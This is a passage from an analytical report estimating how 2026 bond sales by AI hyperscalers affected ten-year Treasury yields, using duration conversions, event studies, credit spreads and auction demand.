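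PIMCO's leaders also expect different amounts of pressure in future. Roman said his $2 trillion a year would eventually become too much. He compared it with a US bond market of about $12 trillion, which must mean company bonds, since Treasuries alone are almost three times that. Two weeks later, Karoui was more relaxed. 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026) reports that he expected permit limits and rising costs to delay some data centers, which would spread the borrowing over a longer period. Investors generally expected five large technology companies to spend a combined total of more than $1.2 trillion a year over the next two years, but PIMCO thought they would cut or postpone part of it. If Karoui is right about the delays, risk premiums will build up even more slowly than he allowed for in June.

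### When the Fed is responding to AI

Karoui's June breakdown shows how investors' forecasts of the Fed's rate changed, but not why. If investors expect the Fed to raise its rate because AI investment is adding to inflation, the change appears in the model under expected short-term rates, as does the effect of an oil shock.

PIMCO itself described this channel in an autumn commentary in Advisor Perspectives. It argued that heavy investment in AI, and extra spending by people whose shares had risen, called for tighter financial conditions, meaning higher borrowing costs or lower asset prices. Higher productivity might later allow looser conditions. A Reuters columnist argued that oil had made the rise in yields worse, but that bond markets might finally be responding to larger AI spending plans. The column cites Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial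 firms, which both expect AI investment to raise the neutral rate.

Fed officials including Cook, Jefferson and Warsh have also named AI as a source of demand and inflation, so at least part of the expected increase in the Fed's rate is probably a response to AI. AI's effect on the ten-year yield depends more on the size of that part than on anything in the term premium. If AI accounts for a fifth of the change in expectations that Karoui measured, it added about 8 basis points to the yield by late May. If it accounts for half, it added about 19, more than the whole rise in the term premium.

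Half seems too high an estimate of AI's share of the rise in the spring, when oil was the obvious news and AI spending was no surprise. AI's share may well have been larger by September, when companies had raised their spending plans and Fed officials were talking more about AI. Nobody has measured AI's effect separately from that of the rest of a strong economy.

A trading-desk note reported by Pound Sterling Live suggests that AI debt could raise interest rates even less directly, through the Fed. The note describes rates as increasingly a "supply problem" caused by government deficits and AI companies together, and suggests the Fed may eventually have to raise its rate to control long-term yields, even while the economy weakens. In that case, heavy bond issuance would raise expected short-term rates as well as the term premium, and Karoui's 13 basis points would no longer be a ceiling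 on the effect of AI debt. This is speculative, though. The Fed attributed its September increase to inflation, which was well above target.

The ten-year yield fell by 35 basis points in October even though US investment-grade bond sales passed their annual record that month, which gives some support to Karoui's original view. A longer version of his June note in Advisor Perspectives argues that worries about deficits and AI borrowing don't stop yields from falling when growth slows sharply. PIMCO observed in the autumn that investors bought Treasuries for safety when technology shares fell. But if AI investment had been holding yields up, they should also fall when technology shares do, because AI companies then find it harder to raise money and their shareholders have less to spend.

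## How much long-term debt AI borrowers add

The federal government borrows roughly $2 trillion a year, compared with a few hundred billion dollars of AI bonds. A September chart from the *Financial Times*' Alphaville blog, reproduced by ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, shows the Treasury market growing faster than the corporate bond market, despite the companies' record sales. But the government raises much of its money with bills that mature within a year, which carry almost no interest-rate risk. A dollar of thirty-year Amazon bonds uses far more of investors' limited capacity for that risk than a dollar of bills does.

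### Converting dollars into ten-year equivalents

The conversion needs only the size of a debt and its duration:

ten-year equivalent = (amount × duration) ÷ duration of the ten-year note

At the durations used earlier, 8 for the ten-year note and 15 for a thirty-year bond, $1 billion of thirty-year bonds equals about $1.9 billion in ten-year equivalents. Amazon and Alphabet often sell $5 billion to $6 billion of thirty-year bonds in one deal, according to TwentyFour Asset Management. The thirty-year bonds in such a deal add about $10 billion in ten-year equivalents.

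Most large deals combine several maturities. Amazon's dollar sale in March raised a record $37 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading*. The table below applies the hyperscalers' typical mix of maturities, from TwentyFour's figures for 2025 and 2026, to a deal of that size. Amazon's own mix may have differed somewhat, and the durations are approximate.

| Maturity | Share of the deal | Amount | Duration | Ten-year equivalent |
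|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 years | 59% | $21.8 billion | 5 | $13.6 billion |
| 15 to 26 years | 10% | $3.6 billion | 12 | $5.4 billion |
| Over 26 years | 31% | $11.5 billion | 15 | $21.6 billion |
| Total | 100% | $37 billion | 8.8 | About $41 billion |

The longest bonds account for less than a third of the money raised but more than half of the interest-rate risk. The Treasury sold $540 billion of ten-year notes in the year to June, or about $45 billion a month, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. By this estimate, Amazon's single sale added nearly as much interest-rate risk as a month of the Treasury's ten-year note sales.

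Over the whole deal, each dollar borrowed counts as about $1.10. An estimate based on average maturity would be higher. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that economists at AMRO calculated an average maturity of 16.5 years for the five hyperscalers' dollar bonds from the first three quarters of 2026. AMRO monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. A single bond with that maturity would have a duration of nearly 11, so each dollar would count as about $1.35.

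Average maturity overstates interest-rate risk because a few very long bonds raise the average a lot but add very little risk. Duration, which measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates, grows slowly at very long maturities. At a yield of 6%, Alphabet's 100-year sterling bond has a duration of about 17, compared with 14 for a 30-year bond, because a repayment due in 2126 is worth almost nothing today.

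AI companies also account for more of the interest-rate risk in the corporate bond market than their share of bond sales suggests. Technology and AI borrowers issued about 19% of investment-grade bonds in 2026 but 38% of those longer than ten years, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Record supply meets disciplined buyers*. Banks issue many of the other bonds and usually swap the fixed payments for floating ones, so MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) describes their borrowing as neutral for duration. AI companies, like utilities, prefer to keep paying a fixed rate.

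### The Dallas Fed's estimates

In their February 10 article, De Vere and colleagues started from Wall Street forecasts that AI companies would sell about $300 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026. They assumed that the companies would keep choosing long maturities, and put the result at up to $360 billion in ten-year equivalents, or about an eighth of what the Treasury would supply. Each dollar therefore counts as up to $1.20, a little more than in the Amazon example. The ratio also implies that the Treasury would supply about $2.9 trillion:

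$360 billion × 8 ≈ $2.9 trillion

De Vere and colleagues concluded that the extra supply should raise yields and widen the gap between ten-year and thirty-year rates. They did not estimate by how many basis points.

They looked for signs that AI borrowing was already becoming important. When the Treasury sells more long bonds, it tends to push Treasury yields up relative to the fixed rates on interest-rate swaps. When data center owners use swaps to fix their borrowing costs, they push swap rates up relative to Treasury yields. Both kinds of borrowing should raise thirty-year yields relative to ten-year yields. If AI borrowing was becoming important, a rise in the term premium should therefore have begun to widen the gap between ten-year and thirty-year Treasury yields by more than before, but raise thirty-year Treasury yields relative to swap rates by less.

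De Vere and colleagues checked this with three published measures of the term premium. The gap between ten-year and thirty-year yields had become more sensitive to all three. The thirty-year Treasury yield, measured against swap rates, had become less sensitive to two of them and slightly more sensitive to the third. These results mostly fit what they expected, but AI borrowing isn't the only possible cause. Looser capital rules for banks, for example, also lower Treasury yields relative to swap rates, because they make Treasuries cheaper for banks to hold.

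Their reasoning also weakens one of PIMCO's findings. Karoui saw little change in swap spreads around six surprise AI bond sales and counted this as evidence against crowding out. But investors who sell Treasuries to hedge their new bonds and borrowers who use swaps to fix their rates push the spread in opposite directions. A steady spread could mean that neither effect is large, or that they roughly cancel out.

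In June, Ramaswamy told Reuters that AI-related borrowing was equivalent to roughly 15% of the duration supplied by all Treasury issuance, which he called "a huge number". If the Treasury was still supplying about $2.9 trillion in ten-year equivalents, AI-related borrowing was roughly $430 billion on the same measure. The increase since February is consistent with AI companies borrowing faster than Wall Street had forecast.

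### Why the share ranges from an eighth to two-thirds

Other analysts report much larger shares than the Dallas Fed does, mostly because they compare AI debt with a smaller part of the government's borrowing.

| Estimate by | AI debt | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vere and colleagues, February | Up to $360 billion in ten-year equivalents, full-year forecast | Interest-rate risk of all Treasury sales | About 12.5% |
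| Ramaswamy, June | AI-related issuance | Interest-rate risk of all Treasury sales | About 15% |
| AMRO, November | $160 billion of dollar bonds from five companies, January to September | $800 billion of ten-, twenty- and thirty-year Treasuries | About 20% |
| Nomura, August | Technology companies' borrowing | Treasury bond sales | 25% |
| JPMorgan, September | $303 billion in ten-year equivalents | New long-duration Treasury borrowing | 68% |

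JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest counted about $320 billion of debt from the five hyperscalers and Nvidia, Tiarsmith reports. He included debt of separate entities when the technology company is ultimately responsible for the lease payments. A share of 68% implies he compared the total with only about $446 billion of Treasury borrowing, less than a sixth of the amount the Dallas Fed used. His figures cover only part of the year, but that can't explain most of the difference.

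A comparison with all Treasury sales makes AI debt look too small, because most of those sales replace old Treasuries that investors already held. What strains investors is growth in the total. If the government adds $2 trillion to its debt in a year and the average duration of that debt stays around 5, which is a rough guess, the interest-rate risk grows by:

$2 trillion × 5 ÷ 8 = $1.25 trillion in ten-year equivalents

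The Dallas Fed's $360 billion is 29% of that, and $430 billion is 34%. AI companies are therefore adding perhaps a third as much interest-rate risk as the federal deficit, which is enough to matter, provided investors treat the two kinds of debt as similar.

### The figures from Nomura and Bank of America

Nomura's 25% compares amounts borrowed, though people often cite it as if it measured the effect on interest rates. *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher* (Mark, 2026) reports the figure along with Nomura's estimate that the ratio was five times as high as the year before. The share is also hard to interpret because the Treasury uses "bonds" for twenty- and thirty-year securities and "notes" for ten-year ones. If Nomura used "bonds" that way, its 25% refers to a much smaller amount of government debt than if it meant every Treasury security that pays a coupon.

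Nomura thought AI borrowing was affecting yields. Its strategists wrote in an August 24 report, described in Wallstreetcn's *科技债收益率上升* (2026), that competition between technology companies' bonds and Treasuries was an important reason long-term yields kept rising despite Treasury Secretary Bessent's attempts to hold them down. The ten-year real yield had returned to 2.40%, its level before the Treasury announced larger purchases of its own bonds. The strategists also blamed a growing fear that the Fed was reacting too slowly to inflation, and they did not separate the two effects.

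According to Mark, Bank of America estimated that the surge in corporate borrowing had raised the ten-year Treasury yield by about 0.3 percentage points (30 basis points) in 2026. Mark does not explain how the bank made this estimate, so it's hard to know how reliable it is. The estimate also covers all corporate debt, including AI borrowing, although Mark's opening lines attribute the whole effect to AI.

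AI borrowing accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the growth in all US investment-grade bond sales in dollars, and for a larger share of the growth in long-term bonds. If it accounts for between a third and two-thirds of Bank of America's 30-basis-point figure, AI borrowing added about 10 to 20 basis points.

### A rough estimate from the Fed's bond purchases

When the Fed buys long-term bonds, it reduces the interest-rate risk investors hold, and yields fall. AI companies do roughly the reverse when they sell long-term bonds. Economists have studied the Fed's purchases closely, so their results can also be used to estimate the effect of AI borrowing.

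John Williams, then president of the San Francisco Fed, summarized this research in 2013. The typical study found that $600 billion of purchases lowered the ten-year yield by 15 to 25 basis points. The Fed bought that amount of Treasuries between late 2010 and mid-2011, with an average duration of 5 to 6 years, or about $400 billion in ten-year equivalents.

The amount of long-term debt that AI borrowers add should be net of the duration their existing bonds lose. Bonds lose duration gradually as they approach maturity and have almost none left when they are repaid, so repayment lowers this figure less than it lowers a dollar total. Hyperscalers made up nearly 5% of the main index of dollar investment-grade bonds in August, according to Advisor Perspectives, which would be a little over $400 billion of bonds. If the average duration of those bonds falls by about half a year over twelve months,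 the amount to subtract is around $25 billion in ten-year equivalents.

A low estimate of what AI companies added starts from AMRO's $160 billion, which leaves out Nvidia, SpaceX, smaller AI companies and everything sold after September. A high estimate starts from Ramaswamy's 15%:

Low: $160 billion × 1.1 − $25 billion ≈ $150 billion

High: $430 billion − $25 billion ≈ $400 billion

The high figure is about the size of the Fed's 2010–11 program, but its effect on interest rates should be smaller today because investors have far more savings to absorb the debt. US GDP has grown from about $15 trillion in 2010 to about $33 trillion now, so the same amount of debt is less than half as large relative to the economy. Adjusting for this reduces the low end of the studies' range from 15 basis points to about 7.

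| Effect of $400 billion on the ten-year yield | If AI adds $150 billion | If AI adds $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 basis points (low end, adjusted for the size of the economy) | About 3 basis points | About 7 basis points |
| 25 basis points (high end, not adjusted) | About 9 basis points | About 25 basis points |

The ten-year yield rose by about 100 basis points between late February and early December. On these numbers, AI companies' bonds account for 3% to 25% of that rise. The first row is more believable than the second, since the Treasury market alone has more than tripled since 2010. A middle case, with $275 billion of added risk and a 20-basis-point response adjusted for the size of the economy, gives a rise of about 6 basis points.

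Two differences between the Fed and Amazon make the comparison uncertain. Investors in 2010 also took the Fed's purchases as a sign that it would keep short-term rates low for longer, so the studies probably overstate the effect of supply alone. The Fed also bought Treasuries directly, while Amazon's bonds affect Treasuries only to the extent that investors treat the bonds as alternatives to Treasuries or hedge them.

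In February, Wall Street was already forecasting $300 billion of AI bonds. Yields may well have reflected much of that supply by then, in which case only borrowing beyond the forecast could explain why they rose afterwards.

### What happened on the days of bond sales

AMRO economists Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia directly measured how yields responded to 14 bond sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026, leaving out two announcements made on the same day as major economic news. The ten-year yield's average change was about 3.8 basis points higher on announcement days than on other days. The term premium rose by about 2.5 basis points more, while expected short-term rates showed no clear difference.

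The result is statistically significant, but it is based on only 14 days, so the margin of error is wide. If the ten-year yield usually moves by about 6 basis points a day, the true effect could plausibly be from less than 1 basis point to about 7. The six deals Karoui studied were too few to rule out an effect of this size.

Investors, however, seem to react much more strongly to an Amazon announcement than the amount of debt can justify. If the average deal was worth $20 billion, or about $22 billion in ten-year equivalents, then 3.8 basis points per deal is about 17 basis points per $100 billion. The studies of the Fed's purchases imply 2 to 6 basis points for the same amount.

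Some of the reaction probably fades. Lu and Xia cite research from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, suggesting that a deal's effect is short-lived. They also found little movement in Treasury yields on the days when investors paid for the bonds. But investors can learn from a large sale that a company plans to spend and borrow more than they thought, which could change yields for longer. Lu and Xia add that investors often expect large deals in advance, so part of the effect may come before the announcement and be missing from their measurements.

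If seven of the 14 sales came after February and none of their effect faded, they would have added about 27 basis points, close to the highest estimate based on the Fed's purchases. If most of the effect faded within days, they would have added only a few basis points.

### What could make the effect smaller

Many totals for AI debt include bonds in currencies other than the dollar. By early June hyperscalers had raised $107 billion in dollars and the equivalent of $62 billion in other currencies, according to figures from the research firm CreditSights in GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids*. Aviva Investors' *Bond voyage* (2026) likewise puts the non-dollar share at more than a third in late June. Euro bonds take up room in European insurers' portfolios and affect Treasuries only indirectly. Counting all $169 billion as competition for Treasuries would therefore overstate the direct effect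 by more than half.

Companies that borrow in other currencies can bring the interest-rate risk back to the dollar market with currency swaps. If Amazon sells a fixed-rate bond in euros and swaps it into fixed dollar payments, the other side of the swap takes on that risk by receiving a fixed dollar rate for many years. A count of dollar bonds would leave out the deal.

Other companies may also hold back from selling long bonds while the hyperscalers are borrowing so much, as Karoui found they had by May. Every $10 billion of thirty-year bonds they don't sell offsets about $19 billion in ten-year equivalents. The Treasury could also offset some of the borrowing by selling more bills and less long-term debt. According to Mark, Nomura warned that the volume of long corporate debt might eventually force the Treasury to reconsider how much long-term debt it sells. To offset a sale the size of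 Amazon's in March, the Treasury would have to replace about $22 billion of thirty-year bonds with bills.

### What could make the effect larger

Tiarsmith notes that few hyperscaler bonds are due to mature soon. Repayments will therefore give investors little money to buy new ones in the next few years. When a bank sells new bonds, many of the buyers have just been repaid on its old ones, whereas Amazon has to find buyers who would otherwise have put their money somewhere else.

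Swaps by data center owners may matter more than bonds. De Vere and colleagues reported that people in the market thought these swaps had added $50 billion or more in ten-year equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Ramaswamy told Reuters in June that the amount was probably higher by then. At $50 billion a quarter, swaps would add $200 billion a year, more than the low estimate for bonds. That would raise the ten-year yield by a further 3 to 12 basis points, by the method above. The evidence is anecdotal, though, and Ramaswamy's 15% may already include some of these swaps.

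The bond market is still the hyperscalers' main source of borrowing, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), but insurers and private credit funds also lend to separate companies that build data centers, and banks provide backup funding. A hyperscaler may then sign a long lease on a data center and owe regular payments, much as it would on a bond.

Investors take on interest-rate risk when the building's owner borrows at a fixed rate, or borrows at a floating rate and swaps it for a fixed one, not from the lease itself. Adding the full value of leases to the debt that pays for the same buildings would count those buildings twice.

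The bonds that investors expect could matter more than those already sold, as the estimate from the CBO's rule suggested. Goldman Sachs credit trader Jeffrey Papai expects hyperscalers and chip companies to sell about $340 billion of ordinary bonds in 2027, not counting any large new deals to finance data centers and chips separately. Microsoft, which sold no bonds in 2026, may add to the total.

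Suppose that during 2026 investors came to expect three years of bond sales at Papai's pace, after previously expecting half as much. The unexpected half would be:

$340 billion × 1.1 × 3 ÷ 2 ≈ $560 billion in ten-year equivalents

At the same rates as before, that would add about 10 to 35 basis points to the ten-year yield. This could explain how AI borrowing might have had a noticeable effect even though the bonds sold in 2026 probably account for less than 10 basis points. Nobody has measured how much investors' expectations changed, so the size of the revision is a guess.

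AI companies' long-term debt may grow more slowly than Papai expects. MSCI argues that wider credit spreads make borrowing more expensive for the hyperscalers, and that banks may be close to the limit of the business they can do with these companies. A bank that has lent a lot to Oracle can stay within its limits by buying insurance against an Oracle default, but the price of that insurance has risen even faster than spreads on Oracle's bonds. If banks reach their limits, companies will have to borrow less and either sell more shares or slow their building plans.

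## Whether investors swap Treasuries for AI bonds

Every estimate of how AI bonds affect Treasury yields depends on how readily investors will swap one for the other. Credit spreads are one way to check this. If investors such as insurers see Amazon bonds and Treasuries as near substitutes, heavy borrowing by Amazon should raise both yields together and barely change the spread between them. If the two have separate buyers, Amazon has to offer a wider spread to attract more buyers for its bonds, and the Treasury yield hardly changes.

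Suppose AI companies sell enough bonds to raise their own yields by 40 basis points. The other numbers are invented too:

| How investors see the two bonds | AI companies' yields | Treasury yields | Credit spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near substitutes | +40 | +36 | +4 |
| Partial substitutes | +40 | +10 | +30 |
| Separate markets | +40 | 0 | +40 |

In the middle row, Treasury yields rise by 10 basis points and the spread widens by 30. Someone who looked only at the spread might wrongly conclude that the markets were separate.

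### How far AI companies' spreads have widened

MSCI used this reasoning on September 3 to argue that AI debt may add less to Treasury yields in future. It looked at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five hyperscalers in the main North American index of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. For each company, it tracked the price of those contracts and the spread on five-year bonds, measured over interest-rate swaps instead of Treasuries. Since bond sales accelerated in autumn 2025, spreads on many of the bonds have gradually moved toward ordinary investment-grade levels, so MSCI thinks these bonds now compete less directly with Treasuries.

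Hyperscalers' spreads rose from 50 basis points in September 2025 to 78 in November, according to Bank of America figures cited in Asia Business Daily's *Anxiety Spreads Amid AI Investment Boom... Corporate Bond Credit Risks Sound Alarm*. The average for all US investment-grade bonds was 74 in mid-September, according to Janus Henderson's *Mega issuance and the AI arms race* (2025), so hyperscalers had been borrowing more cheaply than the typical investment-grade company.

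By August 2026 technology companies were paying more to borrow than the typical company. Karen Choi, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, put their spread at 89 basis points, nine more than the market's, in CTV News' *US corporate AI debt surge tests investor limits as fatigue emerges* (2026). In late October the spread on AI-related bonds was about 115 basis points, compared with 78 for the whole market, according to Reuters figures cited by 정.

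| Date | AI or technology bonds | All US investment-grade bonds | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 50 (hyperscalers) | 74 | −24 | Asia Business Daily; Janus Henderson |
| August 2026 | 89 (technology) | 80 | +9 | CTV News |
| Late October 2026 | 115 (AI-related) | 78 | +37 | 정 |

The rows cover different groups of companies, so the 65-point rise in the second column is approximate. Maturities have probably also changed. Longer bonds usually carry wider spreads, so the average spread rises when companies sell more thirty-year debt, even if no existing bond changes price. MSCI avoids this problem by using only five-year bonds, but that excludes the long bonds most likely to compete with long Treasuries. Companies' long bonds have clearly become more expensive to sell. Analysts told CTV News that Amazon's recent $25 billion sale of long-dated bonds priced at roughly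 120 basis points over Treasuries, about twice the spread the company would have paid a year earlier.

Other companies' spreads have hardly changed. The average for the whole market was only 4 basis points higher in late October 2026 than in September 2025. On Bloomberg's index, the average was somewhat higher that week, at 87 basis points, but still well below the ten-year average of about 109, according to 董. If AI companies were using up investors' appetite for credit risk, other companies' spreads should have risen too. But if investors have too much interest-rate risk, yields on Treasuries and on every company's long bonds can all rise by the same amount, leaving spreads unchanged. The steady spreads are therefore evidence against crowding out through credit risk, but not through interest-rate risk.

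MSCI accepts that AI bonds have some effect. It explains in a footnote that, in theory, investors divide their money among all debts according to the yield each offers for its risk, so new bonds of any kind draw some money away from the rest. Various frictions limit this, but "some supply effect is always expected", especially when companies are selling as many bonds as they are now. MSCI also says hyperscalers could borrow so much that they overwhelm debt markets.

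A wide spread makes a bond less like a Treasury, but it also gives investors more reason to sell Treasuries and buy it. MSCI bases its argument on the first effect and mostly ignores the second. It also doesn't consider banks that hedge AI bonds by selling Treasuries and earn more from the trade when the spread is wide.

Bond dealers don't seem to have been adding to Treasury sales in this way. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026) reports that dealers were net short of corporate bonds in August, meaning they had sold more than they owned. A dealer in that position hedges by buying Treasuries. But the figures don't separate AI bonds from other corporate bonds, and other banks and hedge funds may have held the opposite position.

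### Fear of default or too many bonds

Spreads also widen when investors think a company is more likely to default, and that would be unrelated to crowding out. Apollo's Slok favors this explanation. In September he noted that default insurance had become more expensive for hyperscalers but not for banks, the largest group of borrowers. He took this as a sign that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' finances, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*.

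His comparison can't fully separate the two causes. MSCI describes banks buying insurance to stay within their limits on exposure to each hyperscaler, and those purchases would also raise the price of insuring Oracle's debt without changing the price of insuring banks' debt.

Fund managers mostly blame the volume of bonds. In *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, they say they aren't worried about defaults but want better terms because a large but unknown amount of borrowing is coming. John Queen of Capital Group told Chief Investment Officer that some bonds from hyperscaler-type companies with AA or A ratings were trading like bonds rated BBB or BB. Investors either think those ratings are badly wrong or want extra yield for something besides default risk.

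The best evidence on this comes from PIMCO's *The AI split between US dollar and euro investment grade* (Karoui, 2026), which compared bonds that Amazon and Alphabet have sold in dollars with bonds they have sold in euros. The dollar bonds had done worse, although bad news about either company's finances should affect its dollar and euro bonds about equally, because the same company has to repay both.

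Net of repayments, hyperscalers had added $120 billion to the main index of dollar investment-grade bonds by early August and €22 billion to its euro equivalent, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). They made up nearly 5% of the dollar index and 1.2% of the euro index. Karoui interprets the gap as a sign of fatigue among dollar buyers.

He found a similar split in the wider market. The share of dollar bonds whose spreads had widened by at least 30 basis points more than the index over two months reached its highest level since the tariff shock of April 2025. The same share barely moved among euro bonds.

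This is good evidence that supply accounts for part of the widening. However, the gap had already narrowed slightly when PIMCO published the comparison, and longer bonds react more to the same bad news, so a difference in maturities could explain some of the gap. The comparison also can't show whether AI borrowing affected Treasury yields, because if it raised yields on Amazon's dollar bonds and on Treasuries by the same amount, the spread between them would not change.

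Both explanations probably applied in late October. Meta disclosed that its spending commitments had grown from about $700 billion in July to about $825 billion, and that it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Investors learned that they would have to make room in their portfolios for many more bonds and that Meta would owe much more. 董 reports that higher oil prices and political turmoil in France also pushed spreads up that week.

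The 65-point widening can be turned into a rough figure for Treasuries. Suppose half of it, about 32 basis points, came from supply. If Treasury yields rise by some fraction of the increase in AI companies' yields, then:

rise in Treasury yields = spread widening × fraction ÷ (1 − fraction)

With a fraction of one-tenth: 32 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 4 basis points

With a fraction of one-quarter: 32 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 11 basis points

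The right fraction can't be determined from the spread data. But even a fraction of one-tenth, low enough for the two markets to look almost separate, gives an effect close to the 6 basis points in the middle case based on the Fed's bond purchases. For any given fraction, a wider spread implies a larger effect on Treasuries, though people usually assume the opposite.

### Who buys the bonds

BNY holds securities for many large investors, so it can see some of the buying directly. BNY reports that by August, insurers among its clients had added $18 billion of US investment-grade bonds in 2026 and fund managers had added $12 billion. Other companies had added $3 billion, while foreign investors had cut their holdings by just over $1 billion. These amounts are small next to the $120 billion that hyperscalers alone added to the dollar index, so BNY sees only part of the market.

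Life insurers and pension funds are the most likely to swap, because a thirty-year Amazon bond matches the payments they owe decades from now about as well as a thirty-year Treasury and pays more. But many limit their holdings in any one company to 2% or 3% of their assets, Choi told CTV News. A $100 billion pension fund with such a limit can own at most $2 billion to $3 billion of Amazon's debt.

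Investors who don't want more AI bonds seem to prefer other companies' bonds. Loren Moran, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, told BNN Bloomberg that many investors still had cash but wanted to invest it outside the AI boom. Bond deals to finance acquisitions by drug companies and insurers had drawn strong demand with little or no discount. This suggests that another company's bond is a closer substitute for an Amazon bond than a Treasury is.

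Funds that track a broad bond index have less choice. These indexes include both Treasuries and corporate bonds, so MSCI expects AI debt to compete with Treasuries especially strongly among investors who follow them. But the forced selling is small. In a $30 trillion index that is 45% Treasuries, $120 billion of new hyperscaler bonds would make up 0.4%. If funds with $3 trillion tracked the index and received no new money, they would have to buy $12 billion of the new bonds and sell $12 billion of other bonds, including about $5 billion of Treasuries. The Treasury sells more than seven times that in a typical monthly auction of ten-year notes.

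The evidence on foreign investors conflicts. BNY's clients abroad reduced their holdings slightly, but Choi lists foreigners among those who have bought AI bonds. Yardeni Research's figures show heavy foreign buying of both corporate bonds and Treasuries, and are probably more representative because they cover far more investors than BNY's.

Some of the money for AI bonds may come from cash. American money-market funds hold more than $8 trillion, which BNY describes as a possible source of further demand. A saver who moves money from one of these funds into Amazon bonds takes on more interest-rate risk, but nobody has to sell a long-term Treasury to fund the purchase.

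### Buyers who want a high total yield

In June, Max Lukianchikov of Goldman Sachs (2026) said record borrowing had not widened spreads more because buyers cared about the total yield rather than the spread, and weren't worried about the companies' health. The total yield was almost 6% because Treasury yields had risen so much. He added that supply might eventually overwhelm demand.

Suppose such a buyer wants 6%. The company has to pay 1 percentage point more than Treasuries when they yield 5%, but only 0.7 points more when they yield 5.3%. A rise in Treasury yields for any reason, including the war or the deficit, would then keep corporate spreads low. Yardeni had taken steady spreads as a sign that AI bonds were pushing up Treasury yields, but Goldman's explanation is that Treasury yields rose first and kept spreads steady. BNY thinks cause and effect run both ways, because high yields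 attract buyers and so let hyperscalers sell more long bonds, which pushes yields up a little further.

If Goldman's account is right, investors are also less likely to be swapping Treasuries for AI bonds. Someone who insists on a 6% yield would not have bought a Treasury yielding 5%, so they are buying the Amazon bond instead of another company's bond or a private loan.

October fits this account fairly well. 정 points out that Treasury yields fell by more than 20 basis points from their peak while corporate bond spreads rose. But fear would produce the same pattern, because nervous investors swap corporate bonds for safer Treasuries, which lowers Treasury yields.

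### Demand at Treasury auctions

Demand for ten-year Treasury notes was above average at the August and September auctions, whereas it should have weakened if investors were abandoning Treasuries for AI bonds. On September 9 the Treasury sold $39 billion of the notes and received $2.71 of bids for each dollar on offer, according to RTTNews' *Ten-Year Note Auction Attracts Well Above Average Demand* (2026). The average for the ten previous auctions was $2.49, and August's sale drew $2.53.

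*Bond Market Update* (2026) reports that indirect bidders, a group that includes foreign central banks and many fund managers, bought 81.5% of the notes at the July auction, compared with an average of 69.4% over the previous 12 auctions. Direct bidders, who submit their own bids without going through a dealer, bought 10.7%, about half their usual share. Dealers, who have to buy whatever is left, took 7.8%, compared with their usual 10.3%. Demand was therefore better than average, but by less than the indirect bidders' share alone suggests.

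Li Chang, a director at S&P Global Ratings, concluded from September's ten- and thirty-year auctions that investors could handle the growing supply of bonds, 金融界 reports. But the rate the Treasury paid rose from 4.58% in July to 4.68% in August and 4.83% in September, and the ten-year yield reached 5% within about a week of the September auction. Strong bidding therefore rules out a flight from Treasuries, but the growing supply of bonds may still have affected their yield.

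Treasury Secretary Bessent seems to think AI bonds compete with Treasuries. In October he criticized hyperscalers for selling bonds at the wrong point on the yield curve, according to 董. He presumably meant they sell too many long-term bonds.

### BlackRock's case for AI debt over long Treasuries

The best-known investor to publicly prefer AI debt is Rick Rieder, who runs global bond investing at BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager. On October 21 he told CNBC that investment-grade corporate bonds were the best opportunity in the bond market, and described a hypothetical portfolio with a yield above 7%, an average rating of A- and a duration under three years. He didn't name the bonds in it (EconoTimes, *BlackRock’s Rieder Favors Investment-Grade Bonds as AI Funding Grows*, 2026).

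Rieder went further a few days later, calling AI debt more attractive than long-term Treasuries. He now ranked the ten-year note second and used it more as a gauge of the market than as a core investment, 董 reports. He had spent a weekend studying new AI deals and invested significantly in some of them, according to 金融界's *5%收益率美债失宠！贝莱德：主权债券已不是首选，AI债务潮才是多年最佳机会* (2026). On December 4 he repeated the argument, citing a recent bond from an A-rated company that yielded 8.5%, according to 东方财富网's *贝莱德：AI融资热潮催生债券买入良机 收益率超7%吸引力胜过长期美债* (2026). BlackRock benefits if other investors want the debt it has bought, so his argument is partly a sales pitch.

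Rieder's yields are too high for ordinary hyperscaler bonds. Two-year Treasuries yielded 4.76% in November, so a short-term portfolio yielding 7% has a spread of more than 2.2 percentage points, about twice the average for AI-related bonds. He prefers secured debt, for which the borrower pledges assets such as chips or data centers. These bonds resemble Treasuries much less than Amazon's bonds do, and he likes them because they yield so much more. This is evidence against MSCI's view that wider spreads reduce competition with Treasuries.

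In mid-October, however, BlackRock's research arm officially raised long-term Treasuries from underweight (holding less than usual) to neutral and short-term Treasuries to overweight, ending almost six years of advising clients to hold fewer Treasuries than usual. Rieder co-wrote the advice. To make room, BlackRock cut its recommended holdings of US shares and mortgage bonds, 金融界 reports. A PIMCO adviser quoted in the same article said his firm's bond portfolios had their longest duration in a very long time. Two of the world's largest bond investors had therefore become more willing to own Treasuries as AI borrowing set records.

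Rieder's preference for short-term debt matters for Treasury yields if other investors follow him. Suppose a fund sells $100 million of ten-year Treasuries, with a duration of 8, and buys $100 million of AI debt with a duration of 3. The AI debt counts as $37.5 million in ten-year equivalents, but other investors have to buy all $100 million of the Treasuries. Estimates that convert AI debt into ten-year equivalents would therefore miss most of the effect. Rieder has not said whether BlackRock sold any long-term Treasuries to pay for its AI deals.

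## Which part of yields rose, and when

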